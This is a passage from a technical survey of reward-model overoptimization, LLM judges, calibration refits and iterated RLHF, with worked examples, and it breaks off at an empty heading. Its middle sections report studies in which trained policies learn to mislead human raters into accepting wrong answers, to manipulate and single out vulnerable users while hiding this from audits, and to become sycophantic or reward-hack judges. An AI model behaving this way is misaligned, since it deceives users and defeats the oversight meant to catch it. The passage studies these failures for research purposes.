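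*AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained similar systems on preference labels from crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, or a pool of 13 simulated raters built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the pool's labels flipped. The single prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, but its labels were much more consistent. On average, one of its labels differed from the majority of three from the same source in 10% of cases, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

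With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimization against the reward model increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt showed no fall, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The single prompt also rated best-of-1,024 sampling well above PPO, although people preferred the PPO policy.

Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with noiseless labels, so noise isn't necessary for it. Noise probably makes the decline in gold score start earlier, because it makes the proxy less accurate. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that most raters make. It also doesn't settle disagreements that come from different tastes, which a gold model replaces with a single score.

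### Errors that models share

A second model judge might seem a good check on the gold model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such a check adds. They compared judges' choices between two answers with reference labels and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

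n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The main group contained ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between them was 0.21, so the ten estimated the group's average error rate about as precisely as 3.5 independent judges would. The 3.5 figure doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different providers didn't help much, because frontier models from different providers had about the same error correlation as models from one provider. The error correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07, although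 the small judges made many more errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. The cause could be shared training data, unstated conventions among the human raters, or judges reading the criteria too literally, but the study couldn't separate these explanations.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between policies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same family, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Judges also underestimate models that are more accurate than they are. A gold model could therefore undervalue a policy that has surpassed it, and the resulting drop in gold reward would look like overoptimization.

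Model judges and human raters can also agree on which policy is better. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and its starting point in 13.3%. Human raters, who didn't know which policy wrote each answer, preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting point in 8.7%. People declared more ties, but with ties excluded, the trained policy won about 83% of comparisons according to the models and 85% according to people. The raters were not experts and the test was small, so it is better evidence that training improved the policy than of how much it improved.

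### Whether trained policies mislead people

Replacing the gold model with human raters helps only if the raters can recognise a bad answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can undermine this ability. The researchers used tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the policies' answers. In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

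The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and access to the story, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the policy's answers were correct. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

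| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Some of its wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

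Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code left the story out of the reward model's input, so the model could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the blog post's rerun of the original setup, a trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

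Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model with a longer context window and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that never saw the story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The original authors told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either.

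Wen and colleagues' human measurements still show that people under time pressure can become worse at judging a policy after it has been trained, but not that a well-built training run usually has this effect. The result with full stories suggests that a policy is less likely to learn persuasion when it can earn the reward by being right. The programming result is less affected, though the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

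Other evidence comes from user feedback, since users may reward an answer because they enjoy it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained policies on simulated users' ratings. The policies reliably learned to manipulate users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policies learned to target them and treat the rest normally. An audit of 290 random conversations would include only about six with vulnerable users, so the manipulation might barely change the audit's average. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how a policy exploits such a weakness, but not how common the weakness is among people.

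OpenAI reported a case involving real users, in which an update made GPT-4o too agreeable. Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had concerns about its tone and style. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the change. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between ratings and quality in an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got a perfect rating from the evaluator, but empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common in a marketplace task.

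### Which gold-model results hold up

The main argument for gold models is that they make controlled experiments affordable. AlpacaFarm gives prices of $300 per 1,000 human labels and $12 per 1,000 simulated ones. At those prices, the 58,000 labels needed to audit ten runs at twenty checkpoints each would cost $17,400 from people and about $700 from a model. As Liu and colleagues argue, a single gold model also gives all the judges the same target, so differences between runs don't come from a change of raters.

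The rise and fall in quality also appears without a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers compared reference summaries with summaries from policies that had optimized a reward model to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, but strong optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. AlpacaFarm found the same rise and fall with crowdworkers. In Wang's experiment, which used an answer key, judges accepted more wrong answers as training continued.

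Comparing proxies under the same gold model also gives fairly safe evidence of how well each proxy copies its source of labels. Human data support at least part of the finding that larger reward models and more training data help. In the summarization study, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. However, this accuracy doesn't measure how well the reward model holds up when a policy is optimized against it.

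AlpacaFarm ranked whole systems much as human feedback did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 among the systems its researchers had trained themselves. That result used policies from 2023 and training labels from the noisy pool, so it gives little assurance that the rankings would still agree for a policy that has learned to tailor its answers to the judge.

The exact KL distance at which quality peaks is much less likely to carry over to human raters, because it depends on how noisy the labels are. If the only evidence that a method prevents overoptimization is a gold reward that stays high, the claim still needs human evidence. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges would have passed a test that checked only whether the gold reward stayed high.

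Some of this evidence takes little work to collect. If an obvious exploit appears in 5% of a policy's answers, a person who reads 100 random answers has a 99.4% chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting wrong answers that look right, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, requires an answer key or raters with enough time to check the work.

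## Refitting only the calibration map

When an audit shows that the judge's scores no longer match human labels, the easiest repair is to refit the calibration map without changing the judge. The developer fits a new map to labelled answers from the current policy and uses its output as the reward. The audit already supplies the labels, and fitting two parameters takes almost no computing time. If the audit oversampled high-scoring answers, the fit has to use the audit's weights. The developer should hold out some labels to test the new map.

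Refitting the map can make the average score accurate again without changing what the policy learns. The effect on training depends on the kind of map and how the training algorithm uses the reward.

### Choosing a map

The Platt fit has only a slope and an intercept, so it needs few labels. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a non-decreasing step function by merging neighbouring groups of answers whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower share of good answers. Suppose 60% of the answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 are good, but only 40% of those scored above 0.9 are. If the two groups are the same size, the map assigns both 0.50.

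When Li compared calibration methods on the combined scores of several judges, Platt scaling was the most robust default. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it memorised the labels when the scores took only a few distinct values.

An isotonic map can also narrow the range of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 expert-panel scores to correct three model judges that were stricter than the experts. The maps removed the average offset, but they raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, which left the scores closer together.

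A map can also take inputs besides the judge's score, such as answer length. Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth curve that predicts the label from the score and length, then fit an isotonic map to the ranks of those predictions. In their benchmark, adding length improved the ranking of whole policies.

### A group of four with one exploit

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt. B and C are correct, A and D are wrong, and A is written in a style that the judge overrates. An audit has found that the judge's high scores are too high, and the refit gives a = 0.5 and b = −1. The table shows each answer's advantage when GRPO only subtracts the group mean, and when it also divides by the group's standard deviation.

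| Answer | Old score | New score | Mean subtracted, old | Mean subtracted, new | Also divided, old | Also divided, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong (exploit) | 0.95 | 0.62 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +1.01 | +1.34 |
| B, correct | 0.85 | 0.47 | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.61 | +0.37 |
| C, correct | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| D, wrong | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −1.62 | −1.40 |

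A still has the highest score because the map preserves the order. The highest score in a group is above the mean unless all the scores are equal, so training keeps making A more likely.

With the division, the refit makes the problem worse, raising A's advantage by a third and causing training to discourage C, which is correct. The sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1, so the old scores of A and B were close together. The refit moves them to the steeper middle of the curve, where A's lead over B grows from 15% of the group's range to 35%. In other groups a refit can reduce the exploit's advantage, but no increasing map can make it negative.

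A linear change does nothing at all when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If every reward r becomes αr + β, with α > 0, then

[αr + β − (α · mean + β)] / (α · standard deviation) = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

*ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds even if α and β differ from prompt to prompt, so a separate linear correction for each prompt wouldn't help either. The Platt map is linear on the logit scale, so if the reward is the logit instead of the probability, refitting the map leaves every advantage unchanged. The refit in the table has an effect only because the sigmoid is nonlinear, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standardization doesn't cancel such nonlinear changes. In groups of two, even these changes have no effect, because only the sign of the difference between the two rewards survives standardization, as *When Rewards Depend on the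 Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows.

The division also prevents a refit from shrinking the advantages when the judge is unreliable. If the score carried almost no information about the labels, the fitted slope would be close to zero. With a = 0.01, the new scores of A and D would differ by less than 0.01, but A's advantage would still be about 1.28. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same problem in training agents, where standardization could turn a tiny bonus into full-sized advantages when every attempt in a group had failed.

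An isotonic map could at best produce a tie between A and B. The map in the earlier example gives 0.50 to every score above 0.8, so both would get the same reward.

### Maps that can reorder answers

A map with length as an input can move A down the ranking. Suppose A has 900 words, B and D have 400 each, and C has 300, and the audit labels support subtracting 0.6 from the logit for every 100 words above 300. The new rewards are 0.34 for A, 0.76 for B, 0.70 for C and 0.19 for D. A's reward is now below the group mean of 0.50, so training makes A less likely.

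This correction works only while length distinguishes the exploit from good answers. A short answer in the same overrated style would keep its high reward, and the policy can learn to write one. The correction also penalizes answers that are long for a good reason. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, training on the answer key itself raised the average answer length from 837 to 1,049 tokens, so longer answers accompanied real learning.

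Inputs that describe only the prompt, such as its topic or difficulty, can't change the order of answers within a group if the map still increases with the score, because those answers all share the same prompt. These inputs can correct differences between prompts, which a single Platt or isotonic fit can't capture, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

### Where the size of the reward counts

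Refitting affects updates more when they don't divide by the standard deviation. As a judge gets worse at separating good answers from bad ones, refitting the map brings its scores closer together and weakens the update. In Zhou's experiment, a map fitted at the start, when the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers, would give accepted answers 0.27 and rejected ones 0.03. A refit at the end, when the judge accepted 91%, would give them 0.21 and 0.10, which cuts the difference by more than half. Refitting therefore slows training on a failing judge without changing the direction of the updates.

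*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a reward model wrongly accepted or rejected answers and used those rates to correct the training signal. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks and 1.5 on code.

The standard correction applies the error-rate formula from the discussion of audits to each verdict, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. Because the formula is linear, dividing by the standard deviation later would cancel its effect. Without that division, the correction divides every advantage by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With Zhou's rates, this would multiply advantages by about 3 at the start and 20 at the end, so the correction would amplify them more as the judge got worse. That makes sense if the errors are random, because the average signal is then weak but still in the right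 direction. But if the policy has learned to trigger the errors, the correction also amplifies the reward for exploiting them.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the type of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the policy could learn to trigger caused plateaus or collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a correction based on estimated error rates worked well when the researchers underestimated the total error, but performance fell as they overestimated it, because a higher estimate shrinks the correction's denominator.

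Refitting can also change which answer ranks higher when a developer adds the judge's score to another reward. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.4. The first has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If a refit changes the quality scores to 0.6 and 0.45, the second has the higher total, 0.85 to 0.80. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling can cause such reversals under ordinary GRPO. Its method standardizes each reward before adding them, which removes the dependence on scale.

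Calibrated probabilities can also be used to combine rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) adds the logarithms of the probabilities that an answer beats a reference answer on each quality. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 for both helpfulness and harmlessness then scores higher than one with 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness, although their raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum.

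The same transformation also reduces the gain from raising scores that are already very high. Under a KL penalty of weight 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely relative to the original policy if the reward is the raw score, but only about 1% more likely if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. In the experiments with PPO and model evaluators, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one and reduced reward hacking. An increasing map can therefore help even though it doesn't change the ranking, but the overrated answer still gets the larger boost.

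A refit can also help in setting the threshold for accepting answers. In Wang's runs, judges accepted more and more wrong answers at a fixed threshold, and raising the threshold would have rejected some of them, along with some correct ones. But the map has to predict whether an answer's human rating would meet the threshold. Suppose people rate half the answers 3 and half 4, and the judge gives them all the same score. A map that predicts the average rating gives every answer 3.5, so none reaches a threshold of 4 even though half should. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found this problem in practice and solved it by calibrating the probability of acceptance directly.

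Small label sets make thresholds unstable. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used 100 labelled answers to choose the confidence threshold above which they would trust a safety judge without a second opinion. Applying the same rule to a new version of the judge would have moved the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two answers. They kept 0.93 because it still met their accuracy target. They also found that harmful answers the judge confidently passed became more common in both runs that converted its probability into a yes-or-no reward, but rarer in all 11 runs that used the probability itself.

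### A judge calibrated once

Agnihotri and Kapoor's November 2026 paper provides the most direct evidence on how a calibration map performs during training. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested and so has an interest in the result. The 27B judge has an extra trained layer that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options. Its Platt map was fitted on four other models' answers to maths problems and then frozen.

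The 1.7B policy trained for 100 steps, and all 25,600 answers were checked against an answer key that didn't affect the reward. For comparison, a second run used the same underlying 27B model but took its probabilities from the softmax, the ordinary next-word distribution, with a Platt map fitted on the same labels.

| | FuturixAI judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
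| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy accuracy on MATH500 after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The first judge's error stayed nearly constant, although its calibration map was fitted to other models' answers. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.9%, matching a policy trained on the answer key. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge's signal.

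Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could help by telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment shows that one calibration map can stay accurate for 100 steps when the judge is strong, but it doesn't test refitting, because there was little drift to correct. Each reward had only one training run, the task was maths, and the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Policies fooled Wang's smaller judges within 50 steps, so judge strength may explain the difference, though the policies and problems also differed.

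In the hard-problem run, the same map was overconfident, estimating an accuracy of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. After 50 steps on those 1,758 problems, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. One run is not enough to tell whether that difference is real.

The paper suggests refitting the map on about 100 labelled hard answers but does not test this. A refit should correct the average probability, but it might not improve the policy. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted only 65% of correct answers, and lowering all the probabilities would reduce that share further. The reward in this run also included credit for partial progress, so the map affected only part of it.

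In tests on fixed sets of answers from other models, refitting the maths map with 100 labels reduced ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090, with an improvement in 19 of 20 random splits. On graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.075. Using an old map in a new domain can also make calibration worse. The softmax judge's maths map increased its ECE in all four other domains, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following.

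These refits show that correcting the scale takes few labels, but a refit doesn't give the judge information it lacks. Only 74% of the code answers that the FuturixAI judge scored above 0.9 were correct, probably because it read the programs without running them. A refit can lower all those scores, but it can't separate the programs that work from those that fail.

### Editing the judge's prompt

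A developer can also keep the judge's weights and change its prompt. Unlike an increasing map, a new prompt can reorder answers, for example by telling the judge to check for invented sources. But a developer can vary a prompt in far more ways than a two-parameter map, which makes it easier to overfit a small set of labels.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a case from September 2026. An automated process repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt they matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since engineers had rated 15 of the directories and a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled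 the rest.

Rewriting the scoring rules didn't help on the full set. Agreement started at 46.3%, and four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps left it between 42.6% and 46.3%. It rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The judge agreed on five more directories than in the previous round, but each round was run only once.

An earlier version of the process replaced the scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the required format, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the typical human rating.

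Even a real gain in agreement may not carry over to training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Judges that gave their verdict before their critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, the reverse of the order that helped Wahi. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. The ratings weren't consistently more accurate, but they produced fewer ties within groups. A developer who edits the prompt therefore needs a short training run as well as an agreement score.

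A benchmark can miss serious damage from an edit to a judge's written criteria. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 ICLR paper, reports edits that preserved benchmark accuracy but cut accuracy on other data by up to 27.9 percentage points. Policies trained on the altered judges' preferences picked up the bias. The researchers selected the edits to cause a drop, so the worst case is not typical of honest editing. In the longer version, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), edits tuned only for the benchmark did far less harm. Even so, the test of a new prompt should use fresh labels on the current policy's answers, and those labels should not be used to tune the prompt.

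A developer with many labels can let an optimizer adjust the judge's instructions directly. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained *soft prompts*, short sequences of learned vectors placed before the text, while keeping the judge's weights fixed. They trained on 9,615 chatbot responses rated by people and tested on another 1,941. Agreement with people improved in all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities, though the comparison used whichever of two starting points did better on the test set. Giving the judges the raters' longer written guidelines helped all four models detect toxicity but had mixed effects on the other two qualities. Soft prompts need far more labels than a Platt fit. The responses also came from a fixed collection, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement would last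 while a policy trains on the judge's scores.

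## Retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs

Retraining the reward model on labelled answers from the current policy changes which features of an answer raise the score, so the model can learn to score an exploit below a good answer. Refitting the calibration map can lower the exploit's score, but usually not below the good answer's.

The Bradley-Terry loss gives labels on exploits more influence than their number suggests. The size of the correction from each pair is 1 minus the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores an exploit one point above a correct answer, and a rater prefers the correct answer. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27, so the correction is 0.73. For an old pair that the model already ranks correctly by three points, the correction is only 0.05. One misranked pair therefore counts about as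 much as 15 such old pairs, and a modest batch of new labels can change the ranking even when most of the data is old.

### The iterated RLHF loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. It starts from a fine-tuned policy π₀ and repeats seven steps in each round k:

1. Draw two answers to each prompt from the latest policy, πₖ₋₁.
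2. Ask people (or a gold model) which answer is better.
3. Combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data, starting from the same base model each time.
5. Choose the reward: the new reward model alone, or a combination of all the reward models so far.
6. Choose the policy's starting weights: those of π₀, those of πₖ₋₁, or a mixture.
7. Train the policy against the chosen reward to get πₖ.

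The old calibration map doesn't carry over to the new reward model, whose scores may have a different zero point. A developer who needs probabilities has to fit a new map, using labels that the reward model hasn't trained on. The developer can also test the reward model itself on held-out comparisons of the latest policy's answers. If the new version doesn't rank these answers better than the old one did, the retraining has failed, and the developer can find this out before training the policy further.

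### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Wolf and colleagues trace the iterated approach to an Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. Reward models trained on the helpfulness choices were very well calibrated overall, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring reply about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicted.

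The reward models were less accurate at comparing good replies. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. New labels directly address only the shortage of good replies in the training data.

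Bai and colleagues also tested whether reward model scores stayed reliable during training. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one of them and scored its replies with both. The two sets of scores matched closely for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores. Both reward models learned from the same kind of data, so they could share errors that this test would miss.

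Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of data at high scores. A policy trained to earn high scores writes replies at the top of the scale, so they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, so they deployed several checkpoints at once to keep the data diverse.

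The helpfulness data came from three sources. The table shows how accurately the final reward model, trained on all three, predicted held-out choices.

| Source of replies | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, by reward-model score | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 67% |

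Even after training on the newest replies, the reward model was least accurate on them. It beat guessing by 24 percentage points on the oldest source and 17 on the newest. Retraining can therefore improve a reward model without restoring the accuracy it had at the start, because the choices become harder.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones. Those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One policy trained against a reward model that had seen 44,000 comparisons from the first source. The other used the same settings and number of comparisons, but with about 15,000 from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

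This is good evidence that newer replies make better training data, and it comes from people instead of a gold model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. High scores also remained unreliable. A one-point gain predicted that people would prefer the new policy about 73% of the time, but the crowdworkers' preferences didn't match such predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policy's replies.

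New labels also have to show the behaviour the developer wants. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and had chosen the more harmful of two replies, so the conversations got worse as they went on and the data contained little guidance on how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. More comparisons of this kind would not have helped much, because a flat refusal already counted as harmless. The team partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

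The practice has since spread. Llama 3's training, for example, went through several stages of sampling, fine-tuning and preference optimization, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes.

### A forecast for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated retraining should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. They also assumed that distances, again measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up, so k rounds that each cover d/k take the policy a total distance of d.

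A single round then gains

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

Multiplying by k and writing ln(d/k) as ln d − ln k gives the total:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain is βd ln k larger than with one long round. The α term adds up to αd for any number of rounds, so retraining reduces only the loss from β.

With α = 1, β = 0.35 and d = 12, the forecast rises quickly with the number of rounds. The gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

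| Rounds | Distance per round | KL per round (nats) | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 17.1 |

The comparison between one round and four is a little unfair, because a developer with only one reward model could stop at the peak, at a distance of 6.4, and keep a gain of 2.2. Four rounds would still produce more than three times that gain.

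The bottom row can't be right, because by the inequality that Aouad and colleagues used, a policy at 144 nats can gain at most √(2 × 144) = 17.0 standard deviations if gold rewards are normally distributed, even with a perfect reward model. The forecast grows without limit, by 2.9 with each doubling of the number of rounds, because the single-round formula is too steep near zero. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they leave to further research.

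The forecast is probably too optimistic for small numbers of rounds as well. A better policy has less room to improve, and its answers are harder to rank, as the falling accuracies in Bai and colleagues' data show. Both would lower α. If α were 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over four rounds, the total gain would be 3.8 instead of 7.4. Constant coefficients also imply that each new reward model ranks the current policy's answers as well as the first one ranked the original policy's, which could require a full-sized batch of new labels every round.

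The assumption about distance fails if a later round has to undo what an earlier one taught, because part of the movement then takes the policy back towards where it came from. The assumption doesn't apply at all if a developer restarts the policy from π₀ in every round, as Bai and colleagues did, because the last reward model then has to guide the policy over the whole distance.

### Four rounds with a gold model

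Wolf and colleagues tested the loop directly. They took prompts from AlpacaFarm and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on its human preferences as the gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty. Each configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one that had four seeds. Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps.

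In the best configuration, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given KL rose. The average gold reward of first-round policies dropped below that of a typical starting answer beyond a KL of about 200 nats. With a restart from π₀, fourth-round policies still had positive gold rewards at those KL values.

The experiment compared the options in steps 3, 5 and 6 of the algorithm.

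| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | pooling was best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | newest reward model; mean score; lowest score; averaged weights | little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models |
| Starting policy | original; part-way to the latest; latest | the original was the most robust |

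#### Which comparisons to keep

Pooling was the most effective single choice, but it also gave the reward model the most data. By round four, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models had learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold may not apply here because the models differ, but the larger dataset surely explains part of pooling's advantage. At a fixed size, a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Ensuring that every prompt appeared once in the sample barely mattered.

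Pooling probably also suits a policy that restarts from π₀. Such a policy first writes answers like those raters saw in round one, and only later writes answers like those they saw in round four. A reward model trained only on the latest answers might be inaccurate at the start of the run. Pooling keeps labels for answers from every stage of the run, but training the reward model takes more compute with every round.

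#### Whether to keep old reward models

A developer could avoid that cost by keeping the old reward models and combining their scores. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did not clearly beat using the newest model alone. This isn't surprising, since the old models weren't trained on the answers that later caused trouble. Suppose an old model gives an exploit 0.9 and the new one gives it 0.2, on the same scale. The mean is 0.55, so averaging cancels half of the correction. Taking the lower score keeps the whole correction, but it also keeps every error where an old model underrated a good answer.

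With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean and taking the lowest score both improved greatly and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer during training, while pooling requires running only one.

#### Where the policy should start

Continuing training from the latest policy worked badly. After the policy overoptimized again in the second round, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the newer reward model. Restarting from π₀ with the same data gave better policies in every round. Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy almost always writes the same kind of answer, it rarely produces a better one for the new reward model to reinforce.

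They also tried a compromise that averages weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy.

This improved steadily over the rounds, especially with the larger reward models, but it couldn't rescue the seeds that had overoptimized most strongly.

These results depend on how long each round lasts. Every round ran for the full 6,000 steps, so the policies often went far past the point where gold reward peaked. A developer who audits the policy and stops earlier would have a better policy to continue from, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. Restarting discards the useful part of earlier training along with the exploits.

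#### What remained after four rounds

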